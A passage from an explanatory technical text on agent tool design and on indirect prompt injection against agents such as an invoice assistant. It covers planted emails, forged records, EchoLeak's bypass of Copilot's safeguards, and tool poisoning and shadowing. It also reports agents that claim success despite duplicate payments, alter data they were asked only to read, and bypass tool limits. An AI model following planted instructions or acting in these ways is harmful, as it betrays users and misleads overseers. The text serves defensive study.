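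The host can undo much of this if it retries failed calls automatically. Li tested a common kind of client software that resends a request after a timeout. The resending cut the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because actions were duplicated before the model saw an error. Automatic retries are safe for `search_inbox`, and for `commit_payment` with its fixed identifier, but not for the original `pay_invoice`.

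The preview catches different mistakes, such as misread amounts. If the model reads €4,200 as €42,000, `propose_payment` can compare the amount with the purchase order before any money moves. The model may not read the preview carefully, so the preview is mainly useful as a step where code can check the payment and, if the company wants, a person can approve it. Details such as the supplier's account may also change between the two steps. `commit_payment` should check the record again and refuse the payment if the record no longer matches the preview.

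Wang tested interfaces with protections of this kind on three models, keeping the tasks and faults the same. Duplicate effects fell by 56.9 percentage points, and unsafe actions based on outdated records or withdrawn permissions fell by 50.0 points. Wang designed the tasks to trigger these failures, so the figures measure how well the protections work when they are needed, not how often they are needed.

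Splitting the tool makes the result of a payment more predictable but the agent's steps slightly less so. Three payments now take six calls instead of three, and the model might propose a payment and never commit it. The company can find uncommitted payments by listing open proposals. It shouldn't rely on the assistant's own summary, since in 90% of Li's episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

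### State handles

The payment identifier is a state handle, a string that refers to something the server has stored. The current version of MCP has no sessions, so two calls that come over the same connection don't necessarily belong together. If a server needs to keep state between calls, MCP recommends that it return a handle and accept it as an argument later. In MCP's example, `create_basket` returns a basket identifier, which the model passes to `add_item`.

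This makes the state visible in the record of calls and lets it survive a dropped connection. But the model has to keep the handle and copy it correctly. A host that replaces old context with a summary might lose the handle, so `get_payment_status` also accepts a supplier and invoice number.

The server must check on every call that the caller has permission to use the handle. In MCP's words, "a handle is a name, not a capability." Handles pass through the model's context and can end up in logs, summaries or emails. If having a handle were enough, anyone who came across `pay_7Q2M9K` could commit the payment. An assistant at an accounting firm that serves many companies might also copy an identifier from another client's message by mistake. And permissions change, so an employee who could approve payments when the assistant proposed one may have moved to another department by the time the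 assistant calls `commit_payment`.

Some servers have no user accounts, so they can't make this check. A handle then works like a password, and MCP recommends making it hard to guess and limiting its lifetime. If handles expire, the tool description should state when, and a call with an expired handle should return an error that tells the model to create a new one.

### Experiments that changed only the interface

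Researchers have tested how much an interface matters by giving the same model the same tasks with different tools. An early paper, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024), tested GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 bug-fixing tasks in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model solved 11.0% of them with an ordinary Linux shell, where an agent types text commands, and 18.0% when it also had commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The editing command rejected edits that broke the syntax and showed the model the changed lines.

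Not every added tool helped. One version of the search command showed matches one at a time, as a text editor does for people. The model tended to go through every match and solved 12.0% of the tasks, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command.

*From Imperative to Declarative* (2025) tests whether an interface for agents that operate desktop software helps simply by giving the model more information. The interface lets an agent declare the intended result instead of working through each step, and it includes a map of the program's menus and controls. The map alone raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 17.3% to 23.5%, while the full interface raised it to 43.2%. A larger model gained nothing from the map alone.

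An interface can also change how consistently an agent succeeds. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) compared six sets of tools with similar capabilities across 11,700 runs of coding agents. The share of tasks solved was similar for all six, but agents with a shell plus small structured tools for searching, viewing and editing succeeded more consistently than agents with only a shell. Adding these tools raised the chance of solving a task nine times out of nine from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, but only from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues think the tools helped by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which weaker models make more often.

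The best interface also depends on the model and the task. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) offered identical operations either as MCP tools or as typed commands. In a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands, but in a simulated online shop it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands. Of 2,004 pairs of runs, 94.3% diverged, usually early. Some of this divergence may be ordinary variation between runs, so the score differences are stronger evidence that the interface matters.

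The software around the model can matter too. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares MCP tools with typed commands on one software task, using seven agent programs. Each interface failed in 3 of 19 runs, although the failures with MCP cost more. Only 6 of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively, because the agents often found another way to do the work. A developer who adds a carefully designed tool can't assume the agent will use it if a shell is also available.

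### The case for a few general tools

Narrow tools work only for tasks their author has foreseen. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms. Agents with ready-made MCP tools, mostly one per operation, completed 33–39% of them, depending on the model. Agents that could write their own requests to the same platforms from a terminal completed 73–79%. When asked to order an iPad, one MCP agent found it in the catalog but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead.

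Missing tools explain only part of the gap. Even on the 444 tasks that the MCP tools covered, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 60.0% with them and 78.8% with a terminal. Many of the tools accepted only a few of the fields that the platform allowed, so an agent could create a record but not fill it in as the task required.

Bechard and colleagues then gave the agent a single tool, `api_call`, which could send any request to the platform. Without a terminal, Opus 4.6 completed 79.2% of the tasks at about a fifth of the terminal agent's cost. The advantage therefore came mostly from the tool's flexibility. The MCP servers in this comparison were ready-made, and a better set of task-shaped tools would probably have done better, but somebody would have to write it and keep extending it.

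Other results support this. In *HyperTool* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 33.3% with one tool that runs sequences of operations, 20.9% when it called tools one step at a time, and 26.9% when it had both options. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.1 points lower on computer tasks when it couldn't use code to work with files. Anthropic now argues that agents scale better when they write code to call tools, because direct calls fill the context with definitions and results. Xu and colleagues found that agents writing Python used 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than agents with a shell, at a similar success rate.

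General tools can make agents less predictable, though. In tests by Xu and colleagues, no model was more likely to succeed over nine runs with the Python interface than with a shell, and the weakest model's rate was 2.0% with the shell and 0.2% with Python. Bechard and colleagues found that terminal agents tried to change data on 73% of tasks, compared with 47% for agents with MCP tools, and that the platforms refused 31% of the terminal agents' attempts and 2% of the MCP agents'. Agents rarely made unrequested changes on tasks that asked only for information (9 of 465 cases for terminal agents and 2 of 466 for MCP agents), but when one task asked only for an access token to be read, three of the four models tried to replace it.

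A narrow set of tools can also be unsafe. On 12 tasks, agents without a suitable MCP tool used one that could create scripts to run their own code on the platform's server. This bypassed the limits of the other tools and was harder to audit than a direct request would have been.

A sensible compromise for the office assistant is to give it general tools for reading and narrow tools for paying. A flexible search lets it handle requests that nobody foresaw, and a bad search usually wastes only time. There are only a few kinds of payment, and they are hard to reverse, so they should go through `propose_payment` and `commit_payment`. This works only if the general tools have no access to the payment system. If the assistant also has a shell with the bank credentials, the model can skip the preview and send the transfer itself.

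### Testing the interface

Since the effect of an interface varies with the model and the task, developers have to test their own. Anthropic recommends realistic tasks that may need dozens of calls. In one of its examples, a customer reports three charges for a single purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and work out whether anyone else had the same problem. A weaker test would tell the agent which log to search and what to search for. Developers should also hold out some tasks and not look at them while improving the tools. Otherwise, they may write tool descriptions that work only on the test tasks.

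Each task should be tested over many runs and in many variants. Bechard and colleagues gave agents ten versions of each type of task on one platform, with different records and values. Opus 4.6 with a terminal succeeded on 78.7% of individual tasks, but succeeded on all ten versions for only 40.6% of task types.

Tests should check the final result and leave the order of calls open. A test that requires `search_inbox`, then `read_email`, then `get_supplier` would fail an agent that sensibly looked up the supplier first. For the invoices, a good test checks the payment ledger for exactly one transfer per invoice, for the right amount, to the account on file, and confirms that nothing else changed. In the study by Bechard and colleagues, an agent created two problem records when the task asked for one, and still passed because the test only looked for a matching record.

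Some runs should include deliberate faults, such as timeouts before, during and after the payment. Requests should also be worded the way users would word them. A user might write "Pay this week's supplier invoices" without asking for each payment to be made only once. Li's instructions normally ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% of the episodes in which checking could have prevented them.

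## How text an agent reads can redirect it

The invoice assistant reads the company's mail, and anyone who knows the company's address can send it a message. An attacker can therefore place instructions in content the agent will read so that it does something its user did not ask for, which is called indirect prompt injection. The instructions can also be in web pages, shared documents, calendar invitations, or descriptions of the agent's tools that a stranger wrote.

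### One email, step by step

Suppose a stranger emails the company a fake invoice from Harbour Paper, one of its suppliers. Below the amount, the stranger has added a paragraph instructing any software that processes the email to skip the supplier lookup and use a new account number for the payment. On Friday the user types "pay this week's supplier invoices". The assistant still has its original tools, including the version of `pay_invoice` that takes an account number.

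| Stage | With the agent | With the script |
|---|---|---|
| Search | `search_inbox` returns the message because it contains the word "invoice" | The search skips the message, unless the stranger has forged an address on the supplier list |
| Reading | `read_email` returns the full text, and the host adds it to the context | The script copies the amount and invoice number from fixed places and ignores the rest |
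| Next action | The model computes its output from the whole context and requests a payment to the stranger's account | The script runs its next line of code, whatever the email contains |
| Execution | The host finds valid arguments and sends the transfer with the company's credentials | The script pays the account on file if the amount matches a purchase order |
| Report | The model reports that it has paid the invoice | The script logs a payment or leaves the message for a human |

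Nothing in the agent's column is a malfunction in the usual sense. The stranger never logged in to anything, the host ran a well-formed request, and the bank received a transfer from a customer who was entitled to make it.

The script also reads text that the stranger wrote, so it can be defrauded. A forged invoice that happened to match an open purchase order could make it pay Harbour Paper too early. But the email can only supply two values, and no wording in it can add or remove a step or send the money to a different account.

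The repaired payment tools would block this theft, because `propose_payment` doesn't accept an account number. But the assistant would still have `send_email`, and another stranger might try to make it forward the company's contracts.

OpenAI found a similar attack while testing the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead. After a security update, the agent noticed the planted instructions and asked the user how to proceed.

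### Why databases can separate data from commands

Databases once had a similar problem. Many programs control a database by sending it commands in a language called SQL. A careless program builds each command by joining its own text to text from a user, such as a supplier name typed into a form. If the name includes the punctuation that ends a value in SQL, the database may run whatever follows as another command. This is SQL injection, and programmers prevent it with a parameterized query:

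```python
cursor.execute(
    "select account from suppliers where name = ?",
    [supplier_name]
)
```

The question mark reserves a place for a value. Whatever `supplier_name` contains, the database only looks for a supplier with that name.

A language model has no equivalent of the question mark placeholder in a parameterized query. The host marks where the user's message ends and a tool result begins, but the model receives these markers as tokens along with everything else. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the same layers of the model process text from trusted and untrusted sources as a single sequence. Training can make a model much less likely to follow an instruction inside a tool result, but it doesn't rule this out, whereas a parameterized query prevents the database from running data as a command.

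In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C attributes the difference between the two attacks to how databases and language models work. A database engine treats commands as operations to perform and data as values to store or look up. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training it to favor instructions, or marking which text is data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

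### From a translation trick to planted web pages

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate text into French. The text contained an instruction to output something else, and the model followed it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and compared it to SQL injection. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

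Willison at first hoped for a counterpart to the parameterized query, with one field for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had separate fields, but instructions in its data field could still redirect it. Separate fields in the interface don't help if the model reads both as one text. In April 2023, Willison added that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. He had already written, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

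In these early cases, the attacker typed the text into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead plant text for the application to retrieve later, without ever using the application. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them.

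Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also foresaw the invoice assistant's situation, listing email as a delivery route and attacks on personal assistants that can read mail, access private data and send messages as a threat. Such an assistant could also send the planted text to other assistants, spreading it like a computer worm.

### The confused deputy

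Part of this problem is known in computer security as the confused deputy, after a 1988 article by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive the debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

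The compiler had the right to change that file, although the customer did not. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to keep the two separate. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that a less privileged party tricks into using the program's authority for them.

Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it. The word has the same meaning in MCP's warning that a state handle is only a name, not a capability.

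The invoice assistant fits the description of a confused deputy because it uses the company's authority over a bank account for a stranger who has none. The remedy is harder to apply here. Tymshare's programmers could tell which part of the compiler wrote statistics and which part wrote debugging output, so they could give each the right authority. The assistant's payment request comes from one calculation over the user's sentence and the stranger's paragraph, rather than from a particular line of code, and the output doesn't show how much each text contributed.

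### Steerability and randomness

It is tempting to blame redirection on the model's randomness, but they are separate properties. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, write an agent's choice of action as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, C, H_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $T$ is the user's task, $C$ is the set of tool definitions, and $H_t$ is the history of earlier actions and their results. The function $\pi$ gives every possible action a probability that depends on $T$, $C$, and $H_t$, and the agent draws one action according to these probabilities.

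Variation is the spread of the probabilities when the history stays the same. Steerability is how far the probabilities move when the history changes. If $H$ contains an honest email and $H'$ contains the stranger's email in its place, one way to measure the move is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid T, C, H) - \pi(a \mid T, C, H')\right|$$

where the sum runs over all possible actions. $D$ is 0 if swapping the emails makes no difference, and 1 if the two emails never lead to the same action.

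If a random number generator picks one of the assistant's five tools, each tool has a 20% chance whatever the emails contain, so the choice varies as much as possible and $D$ is 0. A model at temperature zero, ignoring the rounding differences described earlier, makes the same choice every time it reads the same email. If it always calls `get_supplier` after the honest email and `pay_invoice` after the stranger's, $D$ is 1.

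| | Same choice every time | Choice varies between runs |
|---|---|---|
| An email cannot change which step comes next | Script | Random number generator |
| An email can change which step comes next | Model at temperature zero | Model at normal temperature |

Lowering the temperature is therefore no defense. It can even help an attacker, who can test emails on a similar assistant and then expect one that succeeds to work reliably elsewhere. Randomness isn't a defense either, because the company has to resist every email, while an attacker who can send many needs only one to succeed, so the attacker's chances resemble pass@k.

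A developer has to let emails influence some of what the assistant does, and the aim is for them to influence the right things. If no email could change what the assistant did, it couldn't pay the amount on an invoice or notice that a supplier had withdrawn one.

Models can mistake text for an instruction even when there is no attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies harmless text that happens to look like an instruction, such as to-do notes, formatting hints and traces left by other software. If a supplier forwards an invoice with an old internal note underneath that says "send a copy to Anna when done", the assistant might email Anna, even though the supplier didn't intend the note as a request.

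### Planted falsehoods

Suppose the stranger now leaves out the paragraph of instructions to the assistant. The email is an ordinary-looking invoice for €4,200, with a note that Harbour Paper has changed banks and a new account number. If the assistant uses that number, it does exactly what the user asked and pays the stranger.

*SPA* (2026) describes this as an attack on data flow. The agent takes the steps its user intended, in the right order, but an attacker has chosen one of the values. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also argues, a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still be exposed. The false account number is data, and the assistant needs data to do its job.

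Wang and colleagues call such attacks parameter poisoning. They built 144 pairs of test cases in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings. Both cases in a pair had the same user request, but in one an attacker controlled some of the content the agent read, such as an email, a review or a transaction note. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen value appeared in a tool call the agent actually made. Without added defenses, attacks succeeded in 93% of cases with the open model Qwen3.6-27B and in 58% with GPT-4o. Qwen completed 90% of the tasks when nobody interfered but only 3% under attack.

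GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the Qwen model is fairly small, so the strongest current models may do better. Still, the tests show that an agent can readily accept a value from the wrong place even when it carries out the correct task.

Whether a place is wrong depends on the fact in question. For a task $T$, Wang and colleagues define

$$A_T(r, f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if source } r \text{ may support fact } f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

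The agent can take the invoice number and the amount requested from the Harbour Paper email, but it should take the bank account from the supplier's record. A single trust score for the whole email would therefore be too strict for the invoice number and amount or too lax for the account. A supplier that really does change banks may well announce it in an email that looks just like the stranger's, so someone has to confirm the change through another channel.

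#### Forged records

An attacker can also make untrusted text look like data from a trusted system, rather than just state something false. In a message returned by `read_email`, the mail system fills in the sender field and the sender writes the body. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put text in the body that imitated the end of one record and the start of another. The model then treated part of the body as a second email, apparently from someone the user trusted, which the mail system had never received.

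Choi and colleagues express the difference in symbols. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, which always arrives inside $D_U$. The sign $\Vert$ means that one text includes the other. With a planted command, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

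With a forged record, it behaves as if that text were part of the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

A false bank detail can mislead the model without either confusion, because the model can recognize the text as the body of an email from an outsider and still rely on it.

| What the stranger writes | What the model gets wrong | What a filter for planted instructions could find |
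|---|---|---|
| A command to pay another account | It treats part of the email as an instruction | The command |
| Text laid out like a message from a trusted colleague | It treats part of the body as a record from the mail system | Perhaps nothing, since the forgery need not contain a command |
| An invoice with a false account number | It relies on the email for a fact the email shouldn't settle | Nothing |

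Conventional software resists forged records because it parses data by exact rules. The mail tool marks quotation marks inside the message body as ordinary text, so a parser never mistakes them for the end of a field. A language model instead judges by resemblance. When Choi and colleagues replaced the real punctuation with other characters, which any parser would reject, GPT-5.2 still accepted the forged data in 36–43% of tests.

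When GPT-5.2 was run as an agent, 0.2% of 935 attacks with planted commands succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks with forged data. A filter designed to detect planted instructions flagged about a third of the commands and none of the forged data. The success rates probably differ because OpenAI had trained the model against planted commands, and training it against forged data might narrow the gap.

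The attacks also worked on real products. In Claude in Chrome and two other web agents, a product review could contain a fake "Read More" button with the same identifying number as the page's real "Buy Now" button. An agent trying to read more reviews then bought the product. ChatGPT Atlas resisted this because it gave page elements random identifiers, which the attacker couldn't predict. In the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a stranger's comment could pass as advice from the project's maintainer and get the agent to run the stranger's command. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

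### Confusable deputies and deceived employees

David C of the NCSC suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy did with capabilities. But a language model doesn't distinguish instructions from data, so David C argues that developers can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage. They should assume that an attacker who controls the text a model reads may be able to use any tool the model can use. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

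David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection partly because security staff who know that SQL injection has a complete fix may expect to buy one for prompt injection too. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He fears that companies adding AI to most of their applications could cause a similar wave of breaches.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares the agent to an employee whom outsiders try to deceive. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away money or information. In a 2025 example, outside researchers wrote an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among routine action items, it claimed that the reader's assistant was fully authorized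 to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. When tested with one particular user request, the email worked on ChatGPT half the time.

A filter can't tell from such an email alone whether the assistant really had authorization. OpenAI therefore likens detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It points to how companies manage customer service staff, who can grant refunds and sometimes hear false stories from customers. Companies give these staff rules but expect some lies to succeed, so their software also caps the refunds staff can make.

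OpenAI had earlier compared prompt injection with scams in connection with ChatGPT Atlas, and The Decoder called the comparison misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust, inattention and time pressure, and training can make people more careful, but prompt injection exploits the design of the model, which users can't change. The Decoder argued that the comparison moves responsibility from OpenAI to its users, or suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do.

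People and models fail differently. A model may mistake oddly punctuated text in the body of an email for a second email from a colleague, which hardly any accountant would do. Employees also differ from one another, while thousands of companies may run the same model, so an attacker who finds wording that works on one assistant can try it on all of them. On the other hand, a model doesn't get tired, and a well-designed system can make it check every supplier's record.

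The objection is strongest for planted commands and forged records, and weaker for false bank details, which fool accountants too. No change to the model's design would make it possible to tell from the email alone whether Harbour Paper had moved its account. Each comparison therefore explains part of the problem, and both support limiting what a deceived agent can do. Google's security team doesn't expect a final fix either. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

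### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a major product is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Only people inside an organization can use it, but outsiders can add text to what it searches by emailing an employee.

Aim Labs, a security research group, found that one such email could make Copilot leak whatever was in its context, including internal documents and earlier conversation. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack. It worked as follows:

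1. The attacker sent an employee a long email, divided into parts with headings on common office topics such as employee onboarding and leave of absence. This made Copilot's search likely to retrieve it for many different questions.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about one of these topics. The search put the attacker's text in the context alongside the company's own information.
3. Following the planted instructions, Copilot picked out the most sensitive information in the context and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer.
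4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. The request carried the information to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, so Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click". Microsoft had several safeguards, and the attack got past all of them.

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for planted instructions in incoming text | The attacker worded the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
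| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing links and images |
| A list of sites from which the browser could load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |
| References to the sources of an answer | The email included a request, supposedly for compliance reasons, never to refer to it |

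Ordinary code could close the gaps in the link filter and the list of sites. The classifier's gap was harder to close, because a request to compile information for a project is normal in an office email. No safeguard addressed the underlying problem, which was that an outsider's email shared a context with the company's secrets and could determine what happened to them. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged one to open files for it, the problem Hardy called the confused deputy.

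Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, records that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and that the details became public on June 11. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. The entry in a public vulnerability database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), likewise lists no known exploitation. It shows two severity scores out of 10: 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score assumes that an attacker could, to some extent, alter data and reach beyond the vulnerable component, while the US score assumes that neither was possible.

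Accounts differ on how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered prompt injection theoretical until then. But Willison (2025), in a note on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which planted text makes a model put private data into a link. Those attacks typically needed the user to click the link. EchoLeak's advance was to remove the click and get past the safeguards of a widely used product.

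Copilot also didn't need a tool for sending messages, because displaying an answer was enough to send data out. The invoice assistant has `send_email`, so an attacker would have less work to do.

### What researchers found in live pages and products

Planted instructions now appear regularly on the public web, though on a small share of pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata.

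Site operators had placed about 80% of the instructions in the web archive themselves, often to detect, confuse or keep out automated readers. The most common template was a request for random numbers. Most of the instructions were not attempts at theft, and Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning the same public archive, Common Crawl. It found pranks, requests to promote a business, and a trap that sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few sites had instructions to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments or pranks. However, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

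Finding planted text also doesn't mean it works. When Khodayari and colleagues gave real examples to 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models could see the structure of the page.

Both scans probably missed the more skillful attacks. They started by looking for known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and the EchoLeak email was written to avoid sounding like such an order. An invoice with a false account number would contain no such phrase. The scans also covered public pages, not private mail, where an attacker can choose the victim.

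By the summer of 2026, criminals were using indirect prompt injection to make money. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live sites. In one, an attacker used a fake documentation page to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 license to fix an error. The page included instructions for paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tried the page on 26 models, and four made the payment. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

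*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July. One of them, Manifold Security, found that any other extension in a user's browser could fake a click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attack needed no planted text and worked because Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real. This product flaw is an older kind of confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, and ordinary code can fix it.

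The other campaign Zscaler reported was more like the false bank details example. A fake site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hidden text presented it as the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none of the models were fooled when Zscaler supplied the real site as a reference. The invoice assistant can make a similar check with `get_supplier`, but its original tools don't require it to.

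## Tool descriptions as untrusted input

A tool's description is in the invoice assistant's context from the first step, while an email can influence the assistant only after the assistant opens it. The description may have been written by a stranger, and the model has to read it to learn what the tool does and when to call it, so its author always has some influence over the model's choices. A host can't remove that influence by filtering out instructions, because honest descriptions contain instructions too. For example, the description of `pay_invoice` includes the sentence "Use it only for invoices the company has received", which its developer wants the model to follow.

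### A currency converter that changes payments

Suppose a supplier starts sending invoices in dollars, so an employee adds a free currency converter to the assistant. It comes from a stranger's MCP server and consists of one tool, `convert_currency`, which takes an amount and two currency codes and returns a number. The server has no access to the company's mail or bank account.

Suppose the stranger has also added a false rule to the converter's description, saying that all supplier payments must go through a particular clearing account. The user types "pay this week's supplier invoices", and every invoice is in euros, so there is nothing to convert and the model never calls the converter. But the host puts all six tool definitions in the context, so the model may still follow the false rule when it fills in the account number for `pay_invoice`. The stranger's server receives no request,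 and the record of the run shows only calls to the company's own tools.

MCP's separation of servers doesn't prevent this, because the host merges all their definitions into one list for the model. In the earlier formula for an agent's choice of action, the probability $\pi(a \mid T, C, H)$ depends on the task $T$, the whole set of tool definitions $C$ and the history $H$. If $C'$ is the same set with the false rule added, the effect of the rule is

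$$D_C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid T, C, H) - \pi(a \mid T, C', H)\right|$$

The sum includes payments, and nothing in the formula restricts a description's influence to the tool it describes.

With the repaired payment tools, the false rule couldn't redirect the money. But the converter's description could still lead the model to propose a wrong amount or send copies of the invoices to an outsider.

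### Hidden instructions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for attacks of this kind. The security company built a server with a tool that takes two numbers and a free-text note and adds the numbers, then connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's configuration file and private keys, put them in the note, and not tell the user. When a user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read the files and sent them to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the keys.

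Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer argue in *mcp tool poisoning* (2025) that tool descriptions deserve the same scrutiny as user input and untrusted code. Many applications don't show these descriptions to users at all.

The benchmark *MCPTox* (2025) tests agents with poisoned tool descriptions, using tools from real MCP servers. Earlier benchmarks planted instructions in a tool's output, which reaches the model only after a call, whereas the model reads a poisoned description before the agent has done anything. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MCPTox covered 20 agents. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1-mini, and every agent refused fewer than 3% of them.

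How well a model resists malicious instructions in emails returned by a tool is a poor guide to how well it resists them in tool descriptions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, point out that instructions written for a tool's output mostly stop working when an attacker moves them into a description. Attackers therefore have to write different instructions for descriptions, and developers have to test models against both kinds of attack.

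### Text in one tool that changes the use of another

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with the tool for adding numbers. This time the adding tool's description contained a false rule about where emails had to go. Cursor's agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and didn't mention the change. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP, uses "tool shadowing" differently, to mean a tool that imitates a trusted one.

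Li and colleagues measured how often such attacks work when the agent never calls the poisoned tool. They used 548 test cases from MCPTox and 12 agent configurations. In each case, the user asked for something that a tool on a trusted server could do, such as reading a file. A poisoned description from a different server was meant to make the agent instead call a more powerful tool on the trusted server, such as one that writes files. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called that tool.

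Attacks with hand-written descriptions succeeded in 4% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. Li and colleagues then had language models revise the descriptions, using feedback on which versions worked and which a detector caught. The revised descriptions succeeded in 7% of cases with Qwen3-8B (without reasoning) and in 84% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. All the models tested are well behind current ones, especially GPT-3.5 Turbo, so these rates don't show how often the attacks would work today.

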